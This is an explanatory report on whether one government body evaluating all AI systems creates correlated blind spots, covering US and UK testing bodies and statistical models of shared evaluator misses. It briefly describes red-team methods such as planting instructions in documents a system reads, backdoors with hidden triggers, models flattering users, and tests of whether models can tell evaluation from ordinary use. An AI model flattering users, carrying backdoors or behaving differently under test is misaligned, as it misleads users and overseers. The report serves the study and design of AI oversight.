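# Correlated blind spots when one government body evaluates all AI systems

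## Who tests the AI systems that government agencies use

An AI evaluation is an organised attempt to find out what an AI system can do and how it goes wrong, ideally before anyone depends on it. Government agencies now use AI for jobs as different as removing personal details from documents and helping doctors review colonoscopies, so someone has to evaluate those systems. One option is a central evaluator, a single government body whose verdicts every agency uses. Agencies then don't each have to test the same product. But if the central evaluator misses a fault, nobody else is looking for it, and the fault can enter every agency that relied on the verdict. Such failures are correlated, meaning they happen together more often than they would by chance.

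### What an evaluation involves

In the simplest evaluation, a tester gives the system a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and scores its answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI built with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the testing body inside the US Commerce Department. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help a person make either something useful or something dangerous. The roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. In most cases, the models answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions out of general circulation because models that have learned a widely shared test can score well on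 it without being any better at the underlying task.

A red team tries to make the system fail without following a fixed list of tests. Its members, who may use AI tools of their own, might for instance try to talk the system past its safeguards or plant instructions in a document that it will read. This approach is suited to finding faults that ordinary questions would rarely expose, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

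Agency staff also test AI systems in real workflows, by giving a system the job they want it for and watching how it does. The results depend heavily on what the testers check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out a chain of steps on their own), gives an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, so an agent that made a huge mistake along the way would still pass.

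According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Labor classes only one of its AI uses, a tool that removes personally identifiable information, as high-impact. Suppose a tool like this reliably removes typed names but leaves in names that appear in scanned handwriting. That is a **fault**, a property that should stop the agency from using the system or change how the agency uses it. If an evaluator tests the tool and does not report the problem, that is a **miss**. If the evaluator reports that the tool leaked the name "Jackson", but the word refers to the city in Mississippi, that is a **false alarm**.

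Now suppose the evaluator missed the handwriting problem because all of its test documents were typed. It will miss the same problem in every later scrubbing tool it tests with those documents, however carefully its staff work. This is a **blind spot**, a class of faults that an evaluator systematically misses. Blind spots can also come from a mistaken assumption about how people will use a system, or from too little access to look inside it. Some faults may also fall outside the evaluator's remit. For example, a body that exists to study weapons risks has no particular reason to test a document scrubber on handwriting.

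### How the United States divides the work

CAISSI is the obvious candidate for an American central evaluator. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (House Science Committee, 2026). It took its present name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Older documents use the earlier names.

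CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes the center's remit on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for backdoors, and helps other agencies develop evaluation methods. Developers take part by voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models for some years, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would too. The details later disappeared from the department's website, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. CAISSI still issues draft guidance but has stopped publishing its safety findings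 on particular systems.

CAISI has no power under its remit to approve or bar a product for federal use. Its main questions also differ from those an agency needs answered. Whether a model could help somebody build a chemical weapon matters a great deal, but the Department of Labor can learn almost nothing from the answer about whether its scrubber leaks names.

CAISI comes closer to agencies' everyday choices through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try and compare AI models from different suppliers before buying. According to GSA budget documents cited in GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (May 2026), the platform had 15 pilot agencies and a long waiting list. GSA planned to start charging for it in fiscal year 2027.

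CAISI and GSA signed an agreement in March 2026. The aim, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), is to help GSA and its partner agencies develop methods for evaluating performance, security and functionality "within real-world user workflows". Under the agreement, according to GSA's announcement, CAISI supplies tools and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and the two bodies write guidance, including checklists, to help each agency judge whether an AI tool suits its own work. GSA expects this to keep agencies from duplicating each other's work.

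CAISI contributes methods here, and the agencies reach the verdicts. This is a much smaller role than a central evaluator would have, but agencies can still share blind spots. If a shared checklist omits handwriting, fifteen agencies can each complete it carefully and all miss the same fault. Outsiders can't easily tell how far the testing on USAi follows a common procedure. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a spokesman did not respond to questions about what GSA's evaluation practices were and whether the results would be public.

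GSA has also written testing into its contracts. The news report *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause applies when the government buys AI, but generally not when a contractor only uses AI internally. The government may run "automated assessments" of a contractor's large language model for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or degrades its output, which matters because a supplier can alter a model after an evaluator has passed it.

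The clause, as Will quotes it, gives the right to test to "the Government" without naming a particular body, so the buying agency, GSA or CAISSI could presumably each exercise it. The clause refers to an automated assessment, which is closer to a benchmark than to a red team, and the quoted words do not plainly cover people spending weeks trying to break the product.

The agencies that use AI systems have the greatest duty to test them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, gave them until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to every high-impact use of AI or stop that use. A use is high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment and monitoring for harm afterwards.

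FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including the colonoscopy reviews, and withdrew four others. NASA had not completed an independent review of its only high-impact use. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Several departments, including Commerce, which houses CAISSI, had posted no updated inventory and did not reply. A completed inventory field is also weak evidence of how good the underlying test was.

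Military and intelligence testing follows a separate process. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a classified process to measure how capable AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides which models meet the threshold for hacking capability. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Later that month, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI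 models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the NSA as taking a key role in the programme.

That process measures how dangerous a model is, not whether the armed forces should rely on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a presidential memorandum of 5 June that makes national-security agencies responsible for ensuring that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A month earlier, according to GovWin, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Little is public about how the Pentagon tests those systems for its own purposes.

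### Whether any government has a sole evaluator

The United States does not rely on one government body to test all the AI systems its agencies use. CAISI, the NSA, the GSA and the individual agencies all test these systems or have the right to. NIST, which houses CAISI, has a second testing programme. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that this programme would begin with AI for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

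This mixture of central expertise and testing by many agencies is deliberate. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 (unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) directed NIST to publish guidelines and resources for federal agencies "to conduct their own evaluations" of AI systems for their distinct missions. It also asked CAISI to host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could share what they had learned about building evaluations. The obvious weakness is that some agencies may not do much testing.

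The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. It is better funded than CAISI, and the two worked together on a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. UK AISI is not a regulator and, like CAISI, does not clear products for government departments to use. The two best-known testing bodies therefore do not check all the AI their governments use, though some other government may have a single tester that does.

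A sole evaluator is therefore an extreme case, and governments differ in how close they come to it. Some officials and suppliers would like to move closer. In remarks quoted by GovWin, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". But the order that Trump signed some weeks later disclaimed any mandatory licence. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build tests in any field the government cared about and so provide "a true governmentwide testing capacity".

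### The argument in five premises

The case against a central evaluator rests on five claims:

1. A central evaluator applies the same methods and assumptions to every system it tests.
2. Those methods miss some faults systematically.
3. Agencies rely on the central verdict and do not test again.
4. Separate evaluators would miss different things.
5. The gain from catching more faults outweighs the loss of expertise, consistency and economy that comes with splitting the work.

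The case for using several evaluators instead of one depends on every one of these assumptions. If a single evaluator varied its methods, or if its misses were random, the systems it approved would not all share the same blind spot. If agencies run their own tests, they may catch what the central body missed. If separate evaluators buy the same benchmarks and hire people with the same training, splitting the work raises the cost without removing the blind spot. Even evaluators that differ might together find less than one well-staffed body if each is much weaker.

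On paper, US agencies must test their high-impact AI uses themselves. It is currently hard to tell whether they rely heavily on CAISSI's findings or ignore them. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that the public record did not yet show how agencies use those findings in procurement or other decisions.

Mingyan Liu makes a similar argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objecting that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for dangerous models and decide which models meet it, with no outside party equipped to catch errors. Liu wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors. Liu concedes that this would take time and money, but says this is manageable because the centres already have the staff, secure facilities and Defense Department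 contracts. That may well be right for a small number of frontier models, but the fifth premise must also hold for the much larger task of paying several evaluators to examine every AI tool that every agency buys.

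## What it means for misses to be correlated

People who say that a central evaluator's misses would be correlated may mean that one miss affects many agencies, that one blind spot misses faults in many vendors' models, or that a second evaluator would miss the same faults as the first. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

### Three problems under one name

Suppose the central evaluator passes the document scrubber that removes typed names but leaves in handwritten ones, and 24 agencies install it because it passed. All 24 then repeat the evaluator's one mistake. Following the evaluator is a sensible policy for each agency, which is part of the problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing this problem in 2021. A shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker, yet its correlated failures can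 leave everyone worse off overall than noisier, independent judgements would.

Now suppose the agencies see the danger and buy scrubbers from five vendors, but all five scrubbers leave in handwritten names. An evaluator that missed faults at random, one time in five, would pass all five scrubbers only about three times in 10,000, while an evaluator with only typed test documents would pass all five every time. Buying from several vendors helps here only if one of them happens to have built a scrubber without the fault.

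Models from different vendors can share the same flaw. Researchers at Stanford University (2026) compared advice from AI models with advice from people, and every model they tested took the user's side more often than the human advisers did. On general advice and Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user 49% more often on average. An evaluator with no test for this tendency would miss it in every one of those models.

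*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The figures therefore don't show that the three companies' models share a defect of that size.

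The same difficulty comes up whenever somebody measures correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that how correlated the errors appear depends on what the researcher would have expected from independent models, and on which models and questions are counted. Two evaluators may both miss a fault because they bought the same test set, or because the fault is very hard to find. A government can fix the first problem by buying a different test set, but hiring a different evaluator may do little about the second.

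A government that worries about its central evaluator can pay for a second one, but the second helps only if it catches faults that the first misses. The second evaluator may be institutionally independent, meaning that neither the central evaluator nor the vendor controls it, and still miss the same faults. Statistical independence means that a miss by one evaluator doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

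In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) model how far apart the two senses can be when an AI system does the auditing. In their model, an outside firm whose auditing AI comes from the same family as the audited system finds and reports 8.9% of the faults that the audited system itself missed, in the class of faults where the firm does worst. The figure is 51.6% for an in-house team with a different kind of AI and better protected records. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs rather than measuring them, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The ordering is more informative, because it implies that moving an audit to an outside firm does little if the auditing tools stay the same.

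### One faulty model and 24 agencies

On average, a central evaluator exposes no more agencies to faults than a set of equally good evaluators that don't share their findings.

Suppose 24 agencies want to use the same faulty model, and any evaluator that tests it has a 0.2 chance of missing the fault. If an evaluator's blind spots are fixed, the chance comes from which fault the model has, and a 0.2 miss rate means that one fault in five falls in a blind spot. An agency is exposed if its evaluator misses the fault. We can compare one evaluator serving all 24 agencies with 24 evaluators, one per agency, whose misses are independent.

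| | One evaluator | 24 independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of exposed agencies | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Chance that no agency is exposed | 80% | 0.5% |
| Chance that at least one is exposed | 20% | 99.5% |
| Chance that at least half are exposed | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 24 are exposed | 20% | practically zero |

Correlation does not change the expected number of misses, which is 24 × 0.2 = 4.8 in both columns. With one evaluator the number of misses is always 0 or 24, whereas with 24 evaluators it is usually between 2 and 8. So whether correlation is bad depends on how total harm grows with the number of misses.

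If each exposed agency suffers a separate harm and the total harm is the sum of these, the two arrangements have the same expected harm. An official might still prefer the one whose total harm varies less.

The harm often grows faster than the number of exposed agencies. If one agency has to withdraw its scrubber, it can borrow staff or a different tool from its neighbours. If 24 agencies withdraw the same scrubber in the same week, they have no unaffected neighbours to borrow from. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm grows as the square of the number of exposed agencies. The expected harm is then about 115 units with one evaluator and 27 with 24 independent ones, more than four times as much for the same average number of exposures.

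The square is one example of what mathematicians call convex harm, in which each additional exposure adds at least as much harm as the one before. For any convex harm, if each agency's own risk is held fixed, expected harm is largest when the risks all move together. This is a known theorem, and *Sharp convex bounds on the aggregate sums* (Yin and Zhu, 2016) gives a new proof. Insurers care about this result. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) traces the underlying inequality to a 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya.

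*A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) offers a more realistic version of the 24 agencies. It simulated insurers that used either one shared model of catastrophe risk or a mixture of up to four. All the risk models were equally accurate overall, but each underestimated the danger in a different region. The number of episodes in which firms went bankrupt hardly changed with the number of models, but episodes that bankrupted more than 10% of firms fell from 4,212 with one model to 1,561 with four.

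As in the table, there are about as many failures but fewer very large ones. This result came from a simulation that included trading, capital and reinsurance, so the pattern doesn't depend on the toy example's simplicity. It does depend on the risk models being wrong in different places, which Heinrich and colleagues built into the simulation. Real evaluators may not differ in this way.

Correlation can also help. Suppose all 24 agencies hold a copy of a file that names a confidential witness, and each runs its copy through its scrubber before releasing it to the public. One leak is enough to endanger the witness, and 23 more add almost nothing. The chance of at least one leak is 20% with one central evaluator, but a leak is nearly certain with 24 separate evaluators because each is another chance for error.

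Between these extremes, the safer option switches from the central evaluator to separate ones. If a disaster requires at least six exposed agencies, the separate evaluators have a 34% chance of disaster and the central evaluator is clearly better. If it requires at least seven, the separate evaluators are very slightly safer, with a 19% chance against 20%, and their advantage grows quickly as the required number rises. A different miss rate would move the point where they switch, but the comparison would still depend on how many agencies have to go wrong before the harm becomes serious. People who object to a central evaluator because of correlation are assuming that this number is large.

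### When one catch protects everyone

So far, each evaluator has kept its findings to itself. If the evaluator at the Department of Labor finds that a scrubber fails to remove handwritten names, it should tell the other 23 agencies.

If evaluators share their findings and every agency stops using the model as soon as any evaluator reports the fault, agencies are exposed only when every evaluator misses it. Two independent evaluators with miss rates of 0.2 both miss the fault 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the expected number of exposed agencies drops from 4.8 to just under 1. Splitting the work without sharing changed how exposures were distributed but not their expected number. With sharing, additional evaluators reduce exposures, including in the witness case, because one agency can no longer be exposed alone.

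Sharing findings between agencies helps only if the agencies believe a report and act on it. They will also receive each other's false alarms, and how much harm those do depends on how many evaluators must agree before anyone acts. Since CAISSI no longer publishes its findings on particular systems, American agencies can't assume that findings will be shared.

The 4% also assumed that the two evaluators' misses were independent. If they overlap, the formula needs another term:

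P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The first term is the chance that both would miss the fault if their misses were independent. The second is the extra chance due to correlation. Banks have the same problem with borrowers who may default together, and *Correlation breakdown, copula credit default models and arbitrage* (2009) uses the same formula for those defaults.

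For two evaluators that each miss 20% of faults, the formula simplifies to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. With no correlation, both miss 4% of faults. With a correlation of 0.44, both miss about 11%, so more than half of what gets past the first evaluator also gets past the second. With a correlation of 1, both miss 20%, and the second evaluator catches nothing that the first missed.

Negatively correlated misses are even better than independent ones. If ρ is −0.25, the chance that both evaluators miss is zero. This would happen if the second evaluator always caught what the first one missed, perhaps because it had studied the first one's methods and looked for problems they would overlook. Evaluators that have no contact can't plan this, though staying apart may have other advantages.

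When one evaluator is much better than the other, their misses can also overlap completely even though the correlation looks moderate. Suppose the weaker evaluator misses 20% of faults and the stronger one misses 5%. The highest correlation these miss rates allow is about 0.46, according to the limit given in *Correlation breakdown*. At that point, the weaker evaluator misses every fault that the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing to the stronger one. But someone who reads "0.46" in a report could reasonably think the two were fairly different. It is better to ask for the share of the first evaluator's misses that the second one catches.

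### How many evaluators there really are

With more than two evaluators it helps to have a single figure for how much separate information they provide. Survey statisticians have one. If n evaluators have the same miss rate and each pair has correlation ρ, the effective number of evaluators is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, this equals n. With perfect correlation it equals 1, as it should for 24 agencies that all copy one verdict. In between, it levels off early. At ρ = 0.44, two evaluators count as about 1.4, five as 1.8 and 24 as 2.2. The formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so no number of evaluators would count as more than about 2.3.

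Nobody seems to have measured how correlated government evaluators' misses are, but researchers have measured this for AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other AI systems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The first five were already equivalent to 1.96.

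The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Other panels show a similar pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Changing supplier reduced the correlation more than rewording the instructions did, but left it well above zero. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones on the main set of tests and 2.9 on a set concerned with safety. This reduction applies to agreement as well as to error, so even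 a unanimous verdict carried only about as much evidence as three and a half independent judges would provide. An agency that receives ten clean reports on a model from evaluators this similar should therefore be much less reassured than it would be by ten independent reports.

These judges were answering short questions with fixed answers. A red team that spends three weeks attacking a model has many more ways to differ from its rivals, so the results may not carry over to red teams. They apply most directly to evaluators that use AI judges for grading, which Kohli describes as a standard method for assessing language models at scale.

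The effective number can't be used to calculate the chance that every evaluator misses the same fault. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the number describes what happens when one averages the judges' errors, not the chance that they all err at once. If 24 evaluators count as 2.2 and each misses 20% of faults, raising 0.2 to the power of 2.2 gives about 3%, but that isn't the chance that all 24 miss a fault. For Kohli's experiment, the same calculation gives about 86 questions in 1,000 on which all nine judges fail, while Kohli counted 51. In other cases the result is far too low. When one catch protects everyone, a government needs to know the chance that every evaluator misses, and estimating it takes some account of why the evaluators miss faults together.

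### Faults that every evaluator misses

The simplest account is that some causes defeat all the evaluators at once. Perhaps they all bought the same typed test documents. Let γ (gamma) be the chance that the fault is one of these, so that everyone misses it. Otherwise each evaluator misses it independently with probability q. The chance that all k evaluators miss the fault is then

P(all k miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

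If γ = 0.1 and q = 1/9, a single evaluator misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20% of faults, the same as before. Two evaluators both miss about 11%, and five all miss about 10%, so the second evaluator provides nearly all the possible gain. Adding evaluators shrinks only the second term of the sum. The first stays at 10% because each new evaluator has the same typed documents.

The choice of second evaluator matters more than the number added after it. If the second evaluator also misses 20% of faults but shares no causes of failure with the first, only 4% of faults get past both. Even a poor evaluator that misses 40% of faults would bring the joint figure down to 8%, as long as its misses were independent of the first one's. That 8% is lower than any number of evaluators with the shared documents could achieve. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove the general version of this result, but they warn that complete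 independence is an ideal and that nobody can simply buy it.

Reliability engineers have used this model for decades, for instance to work out how often all of a plant's backup pumps will fail together. The beta factor is their name for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. For an evaluator, it is γ divided by the overall miss rate. In the example it is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so half of each evaluator's misses come from a cause that makes all the others miss too.

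A beta factor of 0.5 is very poor by engineering standards. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a checklist for estimating the beta factor in nuclear plants. An engineer grades the design on eight items, adds up the points and divides by 51,000. The worst grade on every item gives 0.3, and the best gives 0.001. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the expected range under the safety standard IEC 61508 is roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics that are deliberately different from one another. They take the finding that nine AI judges were worth about two, assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and calculate a beta factor of 0.46.

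The example's 0.5 is close to the 0.46 derived from real measurements, but 0.46 is an upper limit because the common-cause model assumes that a cause either defeats every evaluator or has no effect on their overlap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, points out this assumption in its handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). Plant operators have mostly moved to models in which a cause can disable two of three pumps. The NRC says the simpler model can still be useful when there is little information about common causes, which fairly describes AI evaluation.

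Some faults are probably easier to miss than others. Most evaluators might miss handwriting in an unusual script, fewer might miss ordinary handwriting, and hardly any would miss a typed name. Statisticians can represent this by giving each fault its own chance of being missed, drawn from a smooth distribution. They usually use the beta-binomial model, which *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* covers along with others. The table compares it with the common-cause model. Both models have a miss rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.44 between any two evaluators.

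| Number of evaluators | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a common cause | All miss, with faults of varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| 24 | practically zero | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The last two columns agree for one evaluator and for two, as they must, but differ from three onward. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the same problem in machines, where models of simultaneous failure that agree about every pair of components can disagree about larger groups. A government that has compared its evaluators only two at a time therefore can't tell whether a fifth would be a waste of money or would catch a useful number of further faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who credit the objection to a critic named Toeda, conclude that telling the models apart requires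 at least three evaluators looking at the same faults.

In a rough test on Kohli's nine judges, the varying-difficulty model fits better than the common-cause model. The judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39. Given those two numbers, the common-cause model predicts that all nine will be wrong on about 158 questions in 1,000, and the varying-difficulty model predicts about 47. Kohli counted 51. The common-cause model predicts that all nine will be right on about 116 questions, and the varying-difficulty model predicts 288. Kohli counted 290.

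Varying difficulty describes these judges much better than the common-cause model, whose hard floor is too pessimistic. That is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants more than two evaluators, although all nine judges still failed together on one question in twenty. Most of what the models got wrong together was hard for models in particular, rather than for people. Kohli grouped the questions by how much the human readers had disagreed about them, and on this set of questions the grouping explained only about 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall against independent judges.

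## Why one evaluator may miss the same things everywhere

An evaluator repeats its misses when something about it stays the same from one system to the next, such as the list of risks it must look for, the questions it asks, how long it lets each model work, or the officials who decide what it may report. A central evaluator can change some of these whenever it likes but has little control over others. The argument's first two premises are that it applies the same methods to every system and that those methods systematically miss some faults. Both premises are much stronger for the things it has little control over.

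### Faults outside the remit

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to summarise claimants' letters, and the model sometimes omits that a claimant's partner has moved out, a fact that changes what the claimant should receive. CAISSI could examine this model for weeks without noticing the problem, because its national-security evaluations focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 looks even narrower, since it concerns models' hacking abilities.

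More skill or money doesn't remove this kind of blind spot. An evaluator that gets better at measuring how well AI systems hack still learns nothing about how well they summarize. Its verdict may be accurate, but it causes harm when a benefits manager assumes that "passed by the government's testers" covers more than it does.

CAISI has looked beyond weapons and hacking. When it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, it also measured software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. In March 2026, NIST (2026) announced a research collaboration that should also help organisations measure how AI affects productivity. UK AISI's listed publications cover a wider range of topics, including whether models admit to being AI when asked, what chatbots tell voters, and how the phrasing of a question affects how much a model flatters the user. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation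 Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods for testing alignment, which means roughly whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

Governments can therefore widen an evaluator's remit. But even a wide remit won't mention letters that say a partner has moved out, because only someone who handles benefit claims would know that this detail matters.

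### Tests that stay the same

A model can fit a widely shared test because the questions were in its training data, or because developers kept adjusting the model until its score rose. A central evaluator gives developers an unusually strong reason to fit their models to its test, because one good score can make a model eligible for use at every agency.

Private questions make this much harder. DualChem relies on them, and NIST built its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which started in July 2026, around the same idea. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) describes a closed environment where it runs submitted models on data their developers have not seen. It plans to publish each model's scores, with the task and the margin of uncertainty, and keep the data private.

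But private questions can still all be of one kind. Keeping test documents secret stops vendors from training on them, but if the documents are all typed, the test will still miss faults with handwriting. *ChemDIRT* (2026) tested language models on chemistry problems in many different forms and found that performance could change sharply when the wording changed but the meaning did not. Many models succeeded only on a narrow family of tasks or with one way of representing molecules. An evaluator that used only one wording could have got a precise but misleading score.

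DualChem was created to fill a gap like this. Scale told FedScoop that earlier benchmarks focused on explicitly harmful requests, whereas DualChem asks realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. A model could refuse every blatant request, pass the older tests and still give a novice dangerous help. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when they saw high risk and little benefit in a question, but found no such pattern. More questions of the old kind would not have revealed this. DualChem also has a limited scope, since it covers only chemistry, which was the government's choice.

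NIST's programme can test for faults that its own staff wouldn't think of. Outside organisations can submit a dataset from their own field and a task, and NIST tests models on them. For example, a benefits office could submit letters with the important sentences marked, and the Department of Labor could submit handwritten pages.

The programme is still mostly a plan. It started with three tests and results from one model, and all three tests concern image analysis, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests and to make the environment secure enough for sensitive but unclassified information. Testing on benefit claims would presumably need that security. Participation is voluntary, so the programme will test only for faults that someone chooses to submit.

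### How hard the testers push

Evaluators have to decide how long an AI agent may work on a task before they stop it and record a failure. They often set this limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how raising the limit changed the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with an 80% chance of success. The institute measured a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. For the most advanced models, it estimated that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14.

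Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed one simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. The low limit hid the abilities that would worry a security agency most, and it would have hidden them in any model. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so an evaluator that never raised its limit would miss more with each generation, even if its staff made no new mistakes.

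UK AISI itself found this blind spot, which it says is growing. When it published estimates based on the lower token limit, it warned that they might be too low. It now tests models at several limits and is working out how to tell when a higher one would make no difference. Extra tokens don't help on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. This particular blind spot probably poses little risk to the benefits office.

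The institute also relies less on pass rates than it used to. UK AISI has explained that an agent may fail because of a bug in the test, in which case the pass rate alone would make the agent look less capable than it is. Its staff therefore increasingly analyse the record of what the agent did. The second premise was true of the institute's old method, but the first stopped being true when the institute changed that method.

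### Graders, access and staff

An evaluator with thousands of long answers to grade will often use another AI model to do it. According to *SciHazard* (2026), such graders often lack expertise in specialised scientific fields and rely on surface features of the text, so there is a wide gap between their scores and the real danger. Such a grader might pass a harmful answer written in dull technical prose and flag a harmless one that sounds alarming, and it would make the same mistakes with every product it graded.

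Switching to another company's AI judge may not help much, since judges from different companies tend to err on the same questions. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether conversations came from a test or from ordinary use. The conversations all came from ordinary use, and the same six models had produced them. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like ordinary use, so switching to another company's judge would have kept the bias. Checking a sample of grades against human experts is a more direct remedy, though it costs more.

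Developers and hosting companies can also limit what an evaluator sees. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, all involving a single component of the Chrome browser. Other models' scores are based on more tasks from more areas of hacking.

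Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious type of exploit on those 41 tasks, but in a separate simulation it completed a full attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The assessment reports the extra uncertainty, but a reader who saw only the overall score would not learn about the successful attack. A second evaluator with the same access would have faced the same limits, so this kind of blind spot may remain even if a government adds evaluators.

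Staff may look hardest for the failures they already know about. CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. UK AISI appointed an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. People with these backgrounds know a lot about how advanced models fail and how attackers think, but probably few of them have experience deciding claims for government benefits.

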